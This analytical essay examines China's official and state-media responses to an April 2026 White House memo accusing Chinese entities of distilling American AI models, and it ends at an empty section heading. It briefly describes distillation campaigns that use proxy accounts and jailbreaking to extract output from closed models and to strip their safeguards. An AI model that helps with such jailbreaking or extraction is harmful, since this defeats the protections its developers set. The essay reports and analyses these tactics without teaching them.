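# China's response to the American accusation of AI distillation in April 2026

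## The White House memo of April 23, 2026 and the case it made

On April 23, 2026, the White House accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American artificial intelligence (AI) models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), made the accusation in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. The next day Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the charge groundless and urged the United States to stop containing China's scientific and technological development.

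The copying relies on a training technique called distillation. Kratsios objected to foreign companies using it secretly and in bulk on American models whose owners forbid it, not to the technique itself.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Suppose a company wants a cheap model that can do school algebra. Its engineers send a hundred thousand problems to a strong model, save the worked solutions, and train their own model to write similar ones. The company does not have to pay mathematicians to write the solutions, and its engineers do not need to know how the strong model works inside.

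Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the other one the student. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced the method in 2015 to get close to a large model's performance from a smaller one that costs less to run. Their student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. A chatbot's customer usually sees only the finished text, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom the Fudan essay cites, thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies now do, though the older name has stuck. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on national security, developers can use such text at several stages of training, including pre-training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in enormous collections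 of text.

How much a copier gets depends on whether the teacher model is closed or open-weight. The owner of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, keeps its parameters (the numbers set during training) on the owner's servers. Users send questions and get answers under the owner's terms of service, and the owner can close accounts that break them. Outsiders can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them, within the limits of the licence. The Trump White House praised such models in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) for freeing startups from dependence on a closed provider and for letting businesses and governments keep sensitive data in-house.

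Somebody who downloads an open-weight model therefore has the model itself, while somebody who distils a closed one collects many of its answers and still has to train a model on them. People on both sides of the argument blur this distinction. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, admitted in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere took the published parameters and trained them further, which is not distillation, at least in the sense above. The Fudan essay nevertheless presents this as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model.

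### What Kratsios argued

The memo, titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", is listed as NSTM-4 among the National Science and Technology Memoranda of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its core claim is that the US government has information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* examines this claim in detail.

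Kratsios began with how the campaigns work, in a passage that Asia Times printed at length. He wrote that the people running them use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to hide who is asking, together with jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model gives out what its owner trained it to withhold. Much of the case rests on this secrecy. An ordinary customer has no reason to pose as thousands of others, so the disguise suggests that whoever is behind the accounts knew the owner would have refused.

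Kratsios also made an economic argument. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", since a copy can learn only from the answers collected for it. But he said they let foreign companies release much cheaper products that "appear to perform comparably" on certain benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Buyers often compare models by benchmark score and price, so if a copy scores nearly as well and costs far less, the company that paid for the original research can lose the sale. The Fudan essay, which is hostile to the memo, describes much the same mechanism. It notes that training a frontier model once can cost an American company billions of dollars, and that a rival who gets similar abilities cheaply turns that investment from an advantage into a drag on returns.

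Kratsios also argued that distillation campaigns are a safety risk because they let foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols and undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". He also disputed the reputation for openness that Chinese developers have won by giving their models away. *US warns of 'industrial-scale' efforts by China to extract AI technology* (Richman, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come out of malicious exploitation, which implies that a company publishing the parameters of such a model is giving away someone else's property.

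He closed with something like a warning to customers. As American companies get better at detecting and blocking the campaigns, he wrote, foreign developers who rely on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models (quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*).

The memo's claims that the copies are inferior and that they are a threat are reasonably consistent if the harm is mainly commercial. An inferior product can still undercut the original if it looks close enough to a buyer who checks only a few benchmark scores and the price.

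The point about safeguards is weaker. Kratsios wrote that distillation *allows* somebody to remove protections, but he pointed to no model from which anyone had removed them. The danger is also not specific to distillation. A developer who trains a model without American help can leave safeguards out, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, American or Chinese, can try to train them away. Distillation could, however, give a developer a strong model without safeguards instead of a weak one. Whether that has happened depends on how much the Chinese companies gained, which the memo leaves open.

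### Where he drew the line

The memo treats legitimate distillation as a useful part of the AI industry, and Kratsios took care not to condemn the technique in general. He repeated the point publicly in July 2026, when he said that distillation used to make smaller, more efficient models "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. American industry wanted this reassurance. In an open letter of August 2026 on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) asked policymakers not to confuse an ordinary method of improving and testing models with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed ones.

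Kratsios called the campaigns "surreptitious", "unauthorized" and "industrial-scale", and the accusation depends on those adjectives. Whether the use was unauthorized depends on terms of service that the complaining companies wrote themselves, and "industrial-scale" is a matter of degree. The line between acceptable and unacceptable use still isn't arbitrary. Someone with a library card is in a different position from someone who forges ten thousand of them, even if both only read the books. Because the accusation is about conduct, it needs evidence of who did what.

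Kratsios published no evidence. He also named no companies, as Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026) noted at the time, although Anthropic and OpenAI had accused particular Chinese companies in February. A Just Security article that favours sanctions against those Chinese companies concedes that the public debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies that say they were the victims. It adds that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one Chinese developer's work.

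The government said more elsewhere. On April 24, according to the same article, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Outsiders had nothing to check in April, but by July the White House was naming a company in public. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported the White House's claim that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

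The accusation was also worded more strongly outside the memo. In the memo, Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" that the campaigns exist. In a post on X the same day, quoted by MeriTalk, he wrote that the United States "has evidence" and that the purpose was "to steal American AI". Headlines then left out the phrase "foreign entities, principally based in China" and accused China. That phrase describes where the companies are based, without alleging that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns, paid for them or knew of them. A reader in Beijing who saw only the headlines would therefore have seen a broader accusation than the memo made.

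### The four commitments

The memo took effect on the day Kratsios issued it, and it binds nobody outside the government. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) counts four commitments. The administration will:

- share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale unauthorised distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved;
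- help the companies coordinate with one another against such attempts;
- work with industry on best practices for identifying the campaigns, limiting them and repairing the damage;
- explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

Three of these are defensive and borrow from the way the US government already works with companies on cybersecurity. They address the difficulty of detecting distillation when a developer sees only the traffic on its own service, where a campaign can look like many busy customers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that telling them apart was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). He thought that sharing information among the American companies could help.

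The companies had already begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They shared little, according to Just Security, because their lawyers were unsure how much antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission resolved a similar concern about cybersecurity with a joint policy statement, and Congress wrote the position into law a year later. In the April memo, the White House promises to make coordination easier but does not give that kind of legal assurance, so cautious lawyers have little reason to change their advice.

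Only the last commitment is aimed at anyone in China, and the word "explore" makes it a weak one. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* described the memo as a policy statement that announced no sanctions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, guessed that the administration would consider export controls, diplomatic protests and narrow restrictions on technology. The memo did not satisfy people who wanted a harder line. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a brief from a policy institute that favours intervention, called for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy linking distillation to China's access to advanced chips. In the same week a House committee approved a bill on model theft that would authorise sanctions, but it was still far from becoming law.

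China's foreign ministry was responding on April 24 to an accusation and a promise to look into penalties. The memo itself had imposed no penalties on Chinese companies.

### Three weeks before the summit

Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. The Next Web gave the planned date as May 14, three weeks after the memo. The two governments had eased their quarrel over trade and technology the previous October. In January 2026 the administration approved conditional sales to China of the H200, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia, but by April 22, the day before the memo, Nvidia had sold none there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed this to Chinese companies' difficulty getting permission from their own government. Defense One expected both chip controls and intellectual property to come up at the summit.

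Americans had complained about Chinese copying before the memo. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, suggested in 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But Trump said in February 2025 that cheaper AI would be a very good development, and according to Asia Times, criticism in Washington then cooled for almost a year. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the US government's first major response to the companies' complaints. Axios thought the memo could complicate the trip.

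The administration may have timed the memo to raise another grievance before the talks. Or it may have held back because of them, which would help explain why the memo contained a forceful accusation but named nobody and imposed no measures. Chan leaned towards the second explanation when he discussed the House bill, saying that Trump might not want to rock the boat before the visit. The memo's text is consistent with both explanations, and Kratsios did not say why he chose that week.

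The other coincidence came on April 24, when DeepSeek, the best-known of the Chinese developers, released a preview of its V4 model. V4-Pro is an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), well below the American companies' prices for comparable models. It reported that its strongest version beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, and estimated that it was about three to six months behind the best models of the day. Someone who had just read the memo would have recognized the combination of good scores on chosen tests and a low price, while to a Chinese reader the release looked like an answer to the memo. The Fudan essay mentions "strategic timing" but offers no evidence that either side timed its move to the other's.

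The paper that DeepSeek published with V4 also describes distillation, with ten teacher models correcting the student's own attempts. The term applies whether the teachers are a developer's own models or a rival's, and Kratsios complained only about models that belong to somebody else and are off limits. DeepSeek's use of the word therefore doesn't prove the American charge, which depends on whose models the teachers were.

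### Who speaks for China

Several Chinese bodies comment on disputes like this one, and their statements carry different weight. The foreign ministry sets out the government's diplomatic position, mostly through spokespersons who answer reporters' questions at regular briefings. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026), a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo about a White House accusation that China was stealing American AI intellectual property on an industrial scale. The question followed the headlines in describing the accusation as one against China, rather than against the entities the memo accused. Guo answered in three sentences.

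The Chinese embassy in Washington speaks to the American press. Its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, gave a comment to the Associated Press for a story on the memo. The commerce ministry handles trade, sanctions and countermeasures, so its statements matter most when Washington moves from accusing Chinese companies to restricting them, and when Beijing is deciding whether to retaliate.

Chinese state media, the news organisations that the state or the Communist Party owns or runs, relay official statements and publish commentaries. On April 24, for example, China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) carried a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, on Guo's answer. Commentaries argue at far greater length than a spokesperson does. A commentary in *Global Times* or *People's Daily* can show which arguments the authorities are happy to see published, but it does not commit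 the government as a spokesperson's answer does.

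## What the foreign ministry and the embassy said, and how it was translated

Guo Jiakun answered the question about the White House's accusation between questions on trade with Europe and on pandas. The transcript that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that evening contains seven questions. Chinese state outlets asked three, about space exploration, Japanese militarism and an Iranian cargo ship, and foreign reporters asked the other four. In the ministry's English version, Guo used 54 words on AI, 67 on Pingping and Fushuang, two pandas reportedly bound for Atlanta, and more than 250 on Japan.

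CGTN's reporter cited a list of grievances and an online survey when asking about Japan, and Guo replied with a four-paragraph speech. No Chinese outlet gave him a similar opportunity to speak about AI. The ministry doesn't seem to have wanted a quarrel over the memo three weeks before Trump's visit, though one briefing is weak evidence for that. Bloomberg's reporter asked about AI and then about what the pandas meant for relations ahead of the expected meeting between Xi and Trump. Guo talked about friendship and conservation but didn't address the meeting.

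Guo answered in Chinese. The ministry's press office also posts a bilingual transcript, which the English-learning site enfamily (2026) copied as *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference*. Even the question differs between the two languages. In English, the Bloomberg reporter asks about "industrial-scale stealing" of American intellectual property. The Chinese version uses the weaker "large-scale" (大规模) and puts the verb for stealing, 窃取, in quotation marks. Chinese writers use such marks much as English writers do, to distance themselves from a word, so the Chinese wording casts some doubt on the accusation.

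The word "distillation" does not appear in the question or the answer in either language. The reporter asked whether China steals, and Guo responded to that. Neither mentioned how companies train their models.

### The answer, clause by clause

In Chinese the answer is two sentences long and has 75 characters, not counting punctuation. The English in this table is deliberately literal.

| Guo's words | Literal English |
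|---|---|
| 美方有关说法毫无根据 | The US side's claims about this have no basis at all |
| 是对中国人工智能产业发展成就的污蔑抹黑 | They slander and blacken the achievements of China's AI industry |
| 中方对此坚决反对 | China firmly opposes this |
| 我们敦促美方尊重事实、摒弃偏见 | We urge the US side to respect facts and drop its prejudice |
| 停止对华科技遏压 | Stop containing and suppressing China in science and technology |
| 多做有利于两国科技交流与合作的事 | Do more that helps the two countries' scientific and technological exchange and cooperation |

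The noun 根据 in the first clause means a basis or grounds, so taken strictly Guo said that the Americans had nothing to back up their claims, which is slightly different from saying that nothing happened. A government that calls a charge groundless usually wants people to hear a denial, and the news agencies reported it as one. On the strict reading, he had a reasonable point about the memo, since Kratsios had published no evidence with it. His point was weaker for the wider dispute, because Anthropic and OpenAI had accused particular Chinese companies in February. Those claims might be wrong, but showing that they were baseless would require discussing them.

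Guo also did not specify which claims he meant. On April 23, the White House had claimed that foreign entities ran secret campaigns, that these entities were mostly in China, and that what they did was theft. The phrase 有关说法, "the relevant claims", covers all three, so it is unclear whether he thought the campaigns did not exist or thought they were real but Washington was wrong to call them theft.

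In the second clause, Guo moves from what Kratsios accused people of doing to a defence of what the Chinese AI industry has achieved. This is partly a reply to Kratsios, who had disparaged the resulting models as well as the methods. AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026) noted that Guo spoke hours after DeepSeek released its new model, when Chinese pride in the industry was presumably high. But praise for the industry doesn't answer the charge, because a model can be a real achievement and still have been trained partly on a competitor's answers.

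Guo used the phrase "firmly opposes" (坚决反对), which is common in Chinese diplomacy. The ministry's translators wrote that China "firmly rejects it". The change matters a little because in English one rejects a claim as false and opposes a policy as wrong. The Chinese verb is closer to "oppose", so the official English sounds more like a denial of fact than Guo's Chinese did.

In the fourth clause he turned from the accusation to what he wanted from Washington, urging (敦促) the Americans to respect facts, though he did not specify any. 敦促 is a fairly firm verb. Earlier in the same briefing, when asked about a Finnish minister's remark that China's ties with Russia rule out a European trade deal, he only "hoped" (希望) that Finland would take a rational view.

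Guo's use of "stop" in the fifth clause implies that the United States is already holding China back. The memo had restricted nothing, so he most likely meant the controls on advanced chips and the blacklists of Chinese companies that Washington had built up over several years. He may also have been thinking of Kratsios's post on X, which, according to AFP, warned that Washington would "be taking action to protect American innovation". Either way, Guo treated the memo as part of a long-standing American policy. Someone who accepts that description has little reason to ask what the accused companies did, because the policy would explain the accusation whether or not it was true.

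The final clause is friendly in Chinese. 多做 means "do more", which implies that the United States already does at least some of this. The ministry's English version, "choose the course of action conducive to" exchange, sounds more like an ultimatum to choose between two courses.

### What Guo left out

Guo named no company. He spoke of China's AI industry as a whole, although the American complaints concerned a handful of developers.

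Guo did not deny any particular act either. He mentioned neither the proxy accounts nor the jailbreaking that Kratsios had described, and he said nothing that an outsider could check. DeepSeek had once been more specific. Raphael Satter of Reuters recalled its earlier statement that its V3 model used data collected by crawling the web, and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. One can dispute that statement, particularly the word "intentionally", because it is about identifiable data and an identifiable model.

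Guo may have had innocent reasons for not giving a specific denial. A foreign ministry spokesperson probably doesn't know what a private company's engineers did with their accounts, and a denial would become embarrassing if evidence turned up later. He was no more forthcoming on other subjects that day. When the BBC asked how medical information on half a million participants in a British health study had ended up for sale on the Chinese internet, he replied with one sentence about protecting personal information in accordance with the law. General answers are normal at these briefings, so reading this one as a tacit admission would be a mistake.

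More surprisingly, Guo did not distinguish between the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The Bloomberg reporter had spoken of an accusation against China. Guo could have corrected this and said that private firms' training methods were a matter for the firms, which would have distanced Beijing from anything that later came out. Instead he accepted the reporter's framing and presented the companies' work as a national achievement. This made his reply stronger at the time, but it also made the government's credibility depend on what the companies had done, which it may not have known.

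Guo made no threat in April, when there was no penalty to retaliate against and both governments had a summit to protect. In November 2026, when Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips, he promised that China would take "necessary measures", as 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *外交部批美国经济胁迫*.

### Four English versions

Four English translations of the answer appeared within about a day. A Qatari newspaper published AFP's at 11:30, or 16:30 in Beijing if the paper uses local time. Xinhua's was on China Daily's site by 17:38. The ministry's own English transcript is timestamped 19:19. If the ministry first posted it then, AFP and Xinhua had to translate Guo without it, which would explain some of the differences. The Associated Press (AP) also used its own wording.

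| Version | The American claims are | What they do to China's AI industry | What Washington should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese original | 毫无根据 | 污蔑抹黑 | 科技遏压 |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "groundless" | "deliberate attacks" | "containment" |
| Xinhua, in China Daily | "utterly groundless" | "smear and defamation" | "technological coercion" |
| AP, in O'Brien | groundless | smearing its achievements | "suppressing" |
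| AFP | "entirely baseless" | "slanderous smear" | "technological containment and suppression" |

AFP's translation is the closest to the Chinese. It keeps the emphasis of 毫无 ("not the least"), both parts of the insult, and both parts of 遏压.

The ministry's own translators replaced the language of slander, which sounds overheated in English, with the milder "deliberate attacks". But nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "deliberate". The word is defensible, since slander normally implies intent, but it makes explicit a claim about American motives that Guo had only implied. The translators also rendered only the first half of 遏压, as "containment". To an English reader the word recalls American policy towards the Soviet Union, and the ministry was probably content with the association.

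Readers of the AP story would have missed that echo because the story used "suppressing", the other half of the word, which suggests heavy-handed treatment but not a long-term strategy to restrain a rival.

Xinhua's version spread most widely among Chinese outlets. CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) credits Xinhua and has almost exactly the same text as China Daily. Two days later a Chinese diplomacy website reposted it under the heading "FM Press Releases", where a reader could easily mistake it for the foreign ministry's own English. All of these reports use one translation by Xinhua, which is a state agency but does not write the ministry's transcripts. Someone searching for the Chinese position would find "technological coercion" several times and might mistake the repetition for confirmation by several sources.

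Xinhua also left out most of the accusation. Its report mentions only a US accusation "regarding intellectual property of AI laboratories" and omits the words "stealing", "industrial-scale" and "White House". Someone who read only this report would learn that China was indignant about an accusation involving AI and intellectual property, but not what anyone was accused of doing.

### Containment, suppression and coercion

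The phrase that caused the trouble, 科技遏压 (*keji eya*), combines the usual word for science and technology with 遏压 (*eya*), a compound of two verbs. The first, 遏, also appears in 遏制, the ordinary word for containment, which the online dictionary 漢典 (Handian) translates as to check, contain, hold back or keep within limits. The second, 压, means to press. Handian's entry for its traditional form, 壓, defines it first as applying force from above and later as subduing by force. The same character appears in 打压 (*daya*), which Handian explains as striking at someone and holding them down. Together, the two verbs in *eya* describe keeping somebody back and pressing them down at the same time.

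The word Guo used had already appeared in the title of an article by Zhao Minghao (赵明昊, 2023), a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies. The title, *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压*, is roughly "America's containment and suppression of China in chips, from a geotechnological perspective". Zhao applies the word to a set of policies that he thinks are meant to widen the American lead in chips and slow Chinese development. They include export controls, investment screening, cooperation with allies such as Japan and South Korea, and the $52.7 billion that the American government set aside for domestic chip research and manufacturing.

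Paying a company to build a chip factory in Arizona does not force anyone in China to do anything, so Zhao could hardly call the subsidies coercion. An American official would call them ordinary industrial policy. Zhao can still count them as *eya*, because he thinks they help keep China behind.

The usual Chinese word for coercion is 胁迫 (*xiepo*), which the dictionary entry Chinese Notes' *胁迫 (脅迫) xiépò* translates as to coerce, compel or force. Someone who coerces normally makes a demand and stops applying pressure once it is met. The example in HKU's *coercive diplomacy 脅迫外交*, part of a University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters, fits that pattern because it concerns hostage-taking, in which the captor wants something in return. In September 2021 Hua Chunying, then a foreign ministry spokesperson, was answering reports that China might arrest Westerners and use them as "hostages".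 She used *xiepo* in her reply that Washington was the home of coercive diplomacy.

Guo himself had once distinguished in a single sentence between suppression, which affects what a country is able to do, and coercion, which affects what it is willing to do. Global Times' *US blacklists dozens of Chinese entities* quoted him as saying in January 2025 that "no sanction or suppression" would stop China's development and that "no bullying or coercion" would weaken its resolve.

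*Xiepo* also appears in the Chinese term for "economic coercion" (经济胁迫), which Zhao puts in quotation marks because American politicians accuse China of it. Bill Huizenga, the Republican congressman who sponsored the House bill on model theft, did so in the week of the memo. O'Brien quotes him calling the extraction of models "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion". An English reader who put that remark beside Xinhua's headline would think that Beijing was answering Huizenga with his own word, but Guo made no such retort.

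Xinhua's "coercion" is a loose translation of *eya*, but not an absurd one. One sense that Handian lists for the second character is to restrain, force, coerce or compel, illustrated by a classical line about bearing down on someone with the weight of a great state. Chinese officials also mix the ideas of suppression and coercion when it suits them. In his November remarks on chips, Guo listed American interference in China's trade with other countries and the suppression (*daya*) of its high-tech industry, and called these actions typical economic coercion (*xiepo*).

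The choice was still odd, because Xinhua had already used a better word. A year earlier, a ministry spokesperson made a very similar demand after Washington warned companies about using Huawei chips, and Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) used "suppression" in the headline. The spokesperson may have used a different Chinese word then, perhaps *daya*, but "suppression" would still have conveyed half the meaning of *eya*, and AFP's "containment and suppression" would have conveyed all of it.

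The choice of translation affects what the quarrel seems to be about. "Stop technological coercion" suggests that the Americans are applying pressure to get something, and an obvious candidate from the memo is an end to secret distillation. On that reading the two governments could settle the dispute, since Chinese companies could change how they collect data and Washington could drop the threat of penalties. *Eya* suggests that the Americans want to keep China technologically weak whatever its companies do. In that case no change in DeepSeek's behaviour would satisfy them, and there would be little point in discussing it.

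### The embassy's replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington began responding before Guo spoke. The Financial Times first reported the memo on Thursday, April 23, and other outlets followed within hours. Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026) quoted a short reply in which the embassy opposed "the baseless allegations" and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

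Liu Pengyu, the embassy's spokesperson, gave AP a fuller statement. The embassy opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S.", and Liu said that China had always promoted scientific and technological progress through "cooperation and healthy competition". He also gave the same assurance about intellectual property. Liu most likely replied before the Beijing briefing, which took place in the early hours of Friday, Washington time. A version of the AP story in Newsday includes his comment but nothing from Guo, while the version that PBS published around midday on Friday includes both.

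The embassy gave its third reply on Friday, when Satter revealed the State Department's cable to American diplomats about Chinese distillation. By then the embassy had Guo's answer, and it repeated the ministry's English almost word for word, including "groundless" and "deliberate attacks". The language of Thursday's replies did not appear in the part that Reuters quoted. Embassies commonly repeat the ministry's position once the ministry has stated it, and this text was available by 19:19 in Beijing, which is 7:19 in the morning in Washington.

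Thursday's statements contain several things that Guo's does not, most importantly a sentence about intellectual property. Guo was asked about the theft of intellectual property but never mentioned the subject, whereas the embassy raised it twice in a day. The embassy's assurance is vague, and a government can value intellectual property in general while its companies ignore somebody else's. But it commits the embassy to the principle, which Kratsios shares, that these rights matter, so the embassy could not comfortably argue that copying is harmless. It would have to say either that no copying took place or that intellectual property does not protect the answers a chatbot gives its customers, and in April it said neither.

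The phrase "healthy competition" has the same effect. The American companies complain of unfair competition, and Liu said that China lived up to the standard of fair competition. He did not defend secret distillation or say that the standard was wrong.

Liu also said that Washington was suppressing Chinese companies, whereas Guo said that it was suppressing China. Liu's version is closer to the memo, which accused entities, not the state. It probably also sounds better to Americans, many of whom would be happy to see China contained but might hesitate over treating a business unfairly. The difference almost disappears in the AP story, which translated Guo's *eya* as "suppressing", Liu's term, while the ministry translated it as "containment". The memo had not suppressed any company, but Liu may have had the older restrictions in mind, as Guo probably did.

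On Thursday, Liu expressed the embassy's opposition and offered reassurance, but did not tell Washington to do anything. Guo, speaking for the ministry, urged the Americans to drop their prejudice and stop what they were doing. This difference would make sense if the ministry sets out demands and the embassy looks after China's reputation in the American press, but the two may equally have drafted their replies without much coordination in the few hours available.

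The embassy's statement to Reuters on Friday largely repeated Guo's answer but changed the beginning. Guo had referred only to the relevant claims, while the embassy spelled them out as "allegations that Chinese entities are stealing American AI intellectual property". The term "entities" comes from the memo and covers the companies as well as the state. This was the broadest denial that either body issued in those two days, and the only one that clearly extended to firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all of which the State Department's cable mentioned. None of the three had responded to Reuters by the time it published, so the embassy was defending them before they had commented.

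Even this denial depends on what "stealing" means. An official who believes that training a model on another model's answers is not theft could have issued it in good faith without knowing whether the companies had trained their models this way.

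## How Chinese state media argued against the memo

On April 24, Chinese state media did little more than report what Guo had said. Within days, commentators in state media began to argue that training a model on another model's answers isn't theft. Neither Guo nor the embassy openly made that argument in April.

*China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) ran to four short paragraphs in China Daily, time-stamped twelve minutes before the Xinhua report on the same website. Zhou reported that the White House had accused China of stealing from American AI labs "on an industrial scale", which Xinhua left out. Zhou translated Guo's 毫无根据 as having "no evidence", the strict reading of the Chinese. The word "distillation" appears in neither Zhou's article nor the Xinhua text that CGTN (2026) reprinted, and the reporters quoted no engineer, lawyer or accused company.

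### The longer pieces

State media gave reasons for rejecting the accusation only in commentaries over the next four weeks. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), a news report from September, links to an article the paper published in the last week of April. The April article's headline attributes to a "Chinese expert" the view that the accusation reflects "Washington's stigmatization of China's tech progress". Like Guo's complaint about slander, this treats the memo as an attack on the reputation of China's industry. The headline also puts "large-scale theft" in quotation marks, as though quoting the White House. Kratsios's phrase was "industrial-scale", but the ministry's Chinese transcript uses the weaker "large-scale", so the paper may have translated the accusation into Chinese and back.

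On April 27 CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, published an article by Xu Ying, a commentator in Beijing. In *The fallout of US turning a technical term into a geopolitical weapon*, Xu (2026) argued that distillation is an ordinary method and that Washington had begun to call it a threat because Chinese companies were catching up. Xu expected the memo to widen what Washington could restrict, which would harm researchers everywhere. The diplomacy website that had filed Xinhua's report under "FM Press Releases" reposted Xu's article under "Opinion".

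Liang Yilian and Hu Dingkun wrote a sharper piece for Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper. *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (Liang and Hu, 2026) relies mostly on DeepSeek's research record to argue that Chinese developers do not need American models. The newspaper printed it on May 16, two days after the planned date of the Trump–Xi meeting, which Liang and Hu do not mention. They begin with a "recent" Reuters report on the State Department's cable, but the report was three weeks old by then. The editors may have held the piece back because of Trump's visit, though slow editing would explain the gap equally well.

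A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which is not a state media outlet, published the fullest version of the argument on May 20. The unsigned essay first appeared on the messaging app WeChat and does not commit the government to anything.

Between them these writers made four claims. Guo had made none of them outright, though he had hinted at two.

| Claim | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, April 24 | Xu, April 27 | Liang and Hu, May 16 | Fudan University, May 20 |
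|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation is an ordinary technique | Absent | The main argument | Barely touched | Argued, with examples |
| Chinese progress is home-grown | Praise for the progress, nothing on its origin | Praise for the progress, nothing on its origin | The main argument | Argued in technical detail |
| Americans do the same | Absent | Only that developers everywhere use the method | Raised as a question | Argued, with named cases |
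| The real aim is sanctions | Hinted at in the demand to stop "containment" | Argued | Argued | Argued, with a list of bills |

### An ordinary technique

Guo called the American claims groundless, which most people took as a denial. Xu argued instead that there is nothing wrong with distilling a model. Someone can hold both positions, but Xu's argument leaves open whether Chinese companies distilled American models, and Xu doesn't address this. Liang, Hu and Fudan's writers don't deny that Chinese companies trained models on the answers of American ones. The closest any of them comes to a denial concerns a single DeepSeek model.

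State media had already used this defence in November 2025, five months before the memo, when CGTN (2025) published a commentary describing distillation as a widely used way to make models cheaper and more efficient. The commentary named Google, Microsoft and Meta as companies that use it extensively, and its heading called the accusation a smokescreen. Guo did not make this point in April, but *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (People's Daily, 2026) again called distillation normal practice that September.

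Xu gives a fair account of how a student model learns from a teacher, and calls the method "less a competitive trick than a shared language" among developers. Kratsios could have agreed with nearly all of it. Xu ends by asking governments for "a willingness to distinguish between routine practice and genuine risk", but Kratsios had made such a distinction four days earlier. Xu doesn't dispute where Kratsios drew the line, though a critic reasonably could. Readers are left with only the claim that Washington has mistaken a textbook method for theft, because Xu doesn't mention proxy accounts or jailbreaking.

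Liang and Hu quoted only the end of the memo's relevant sentence, starting at "extract capabilities". The full sentence, which Global News printed, opens with the proxy accounts and jailbreaking that distinguish the campaigns from ordinary distillation.

Fudan's writers are more candid. They report the proxy accounts and Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese labs had used fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They also tell their readers that the memo accepts legitimate distillation, but later contradict this by describing the memo as treating any use of American models' output for training as a kind of copying that "steals" from the owner. They make one mistake in paraphrasing the memo, changing foreign entities "principally based in China" to entities "specifically based in China", which makes the accusation sound as if it covered no other country.

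Chinese state media could have made a better argument from the same material. A student model learns the same things from a hundred thousand answers whether or not the teacher model's owner gave permission. If so, Kratsios's language about extracting American expertise applies equally to permitted and forbidden distillation, and the offence lies entirely in the missing permission and the disguise. This argument wouldn't make the campaigns acceptable, but it would make them look more like a breach of contract, perhaps with some fraud, than the theft of a national asset.

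Xu also defends the technique by comparing it to the use of published research. If learning from outputs is theft, Xu writes, "much of modern science collapses into illegitimacy", since engineers routinely build on published results. But scientists publish results so that other people will use them, while Anthropic sells Claude's answers on conditions, including that customers don't use them to build a competitor. Xu's comparison suits open-weight models much better, because their developers publish them for others to build on.

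Near the end, Xu concedes that nobody should dismiss "concerns about intellectual property or unfair practices". Like the embassy in April, Xu accepts the principle without saying which practices would violate it.

### Home-grown progress

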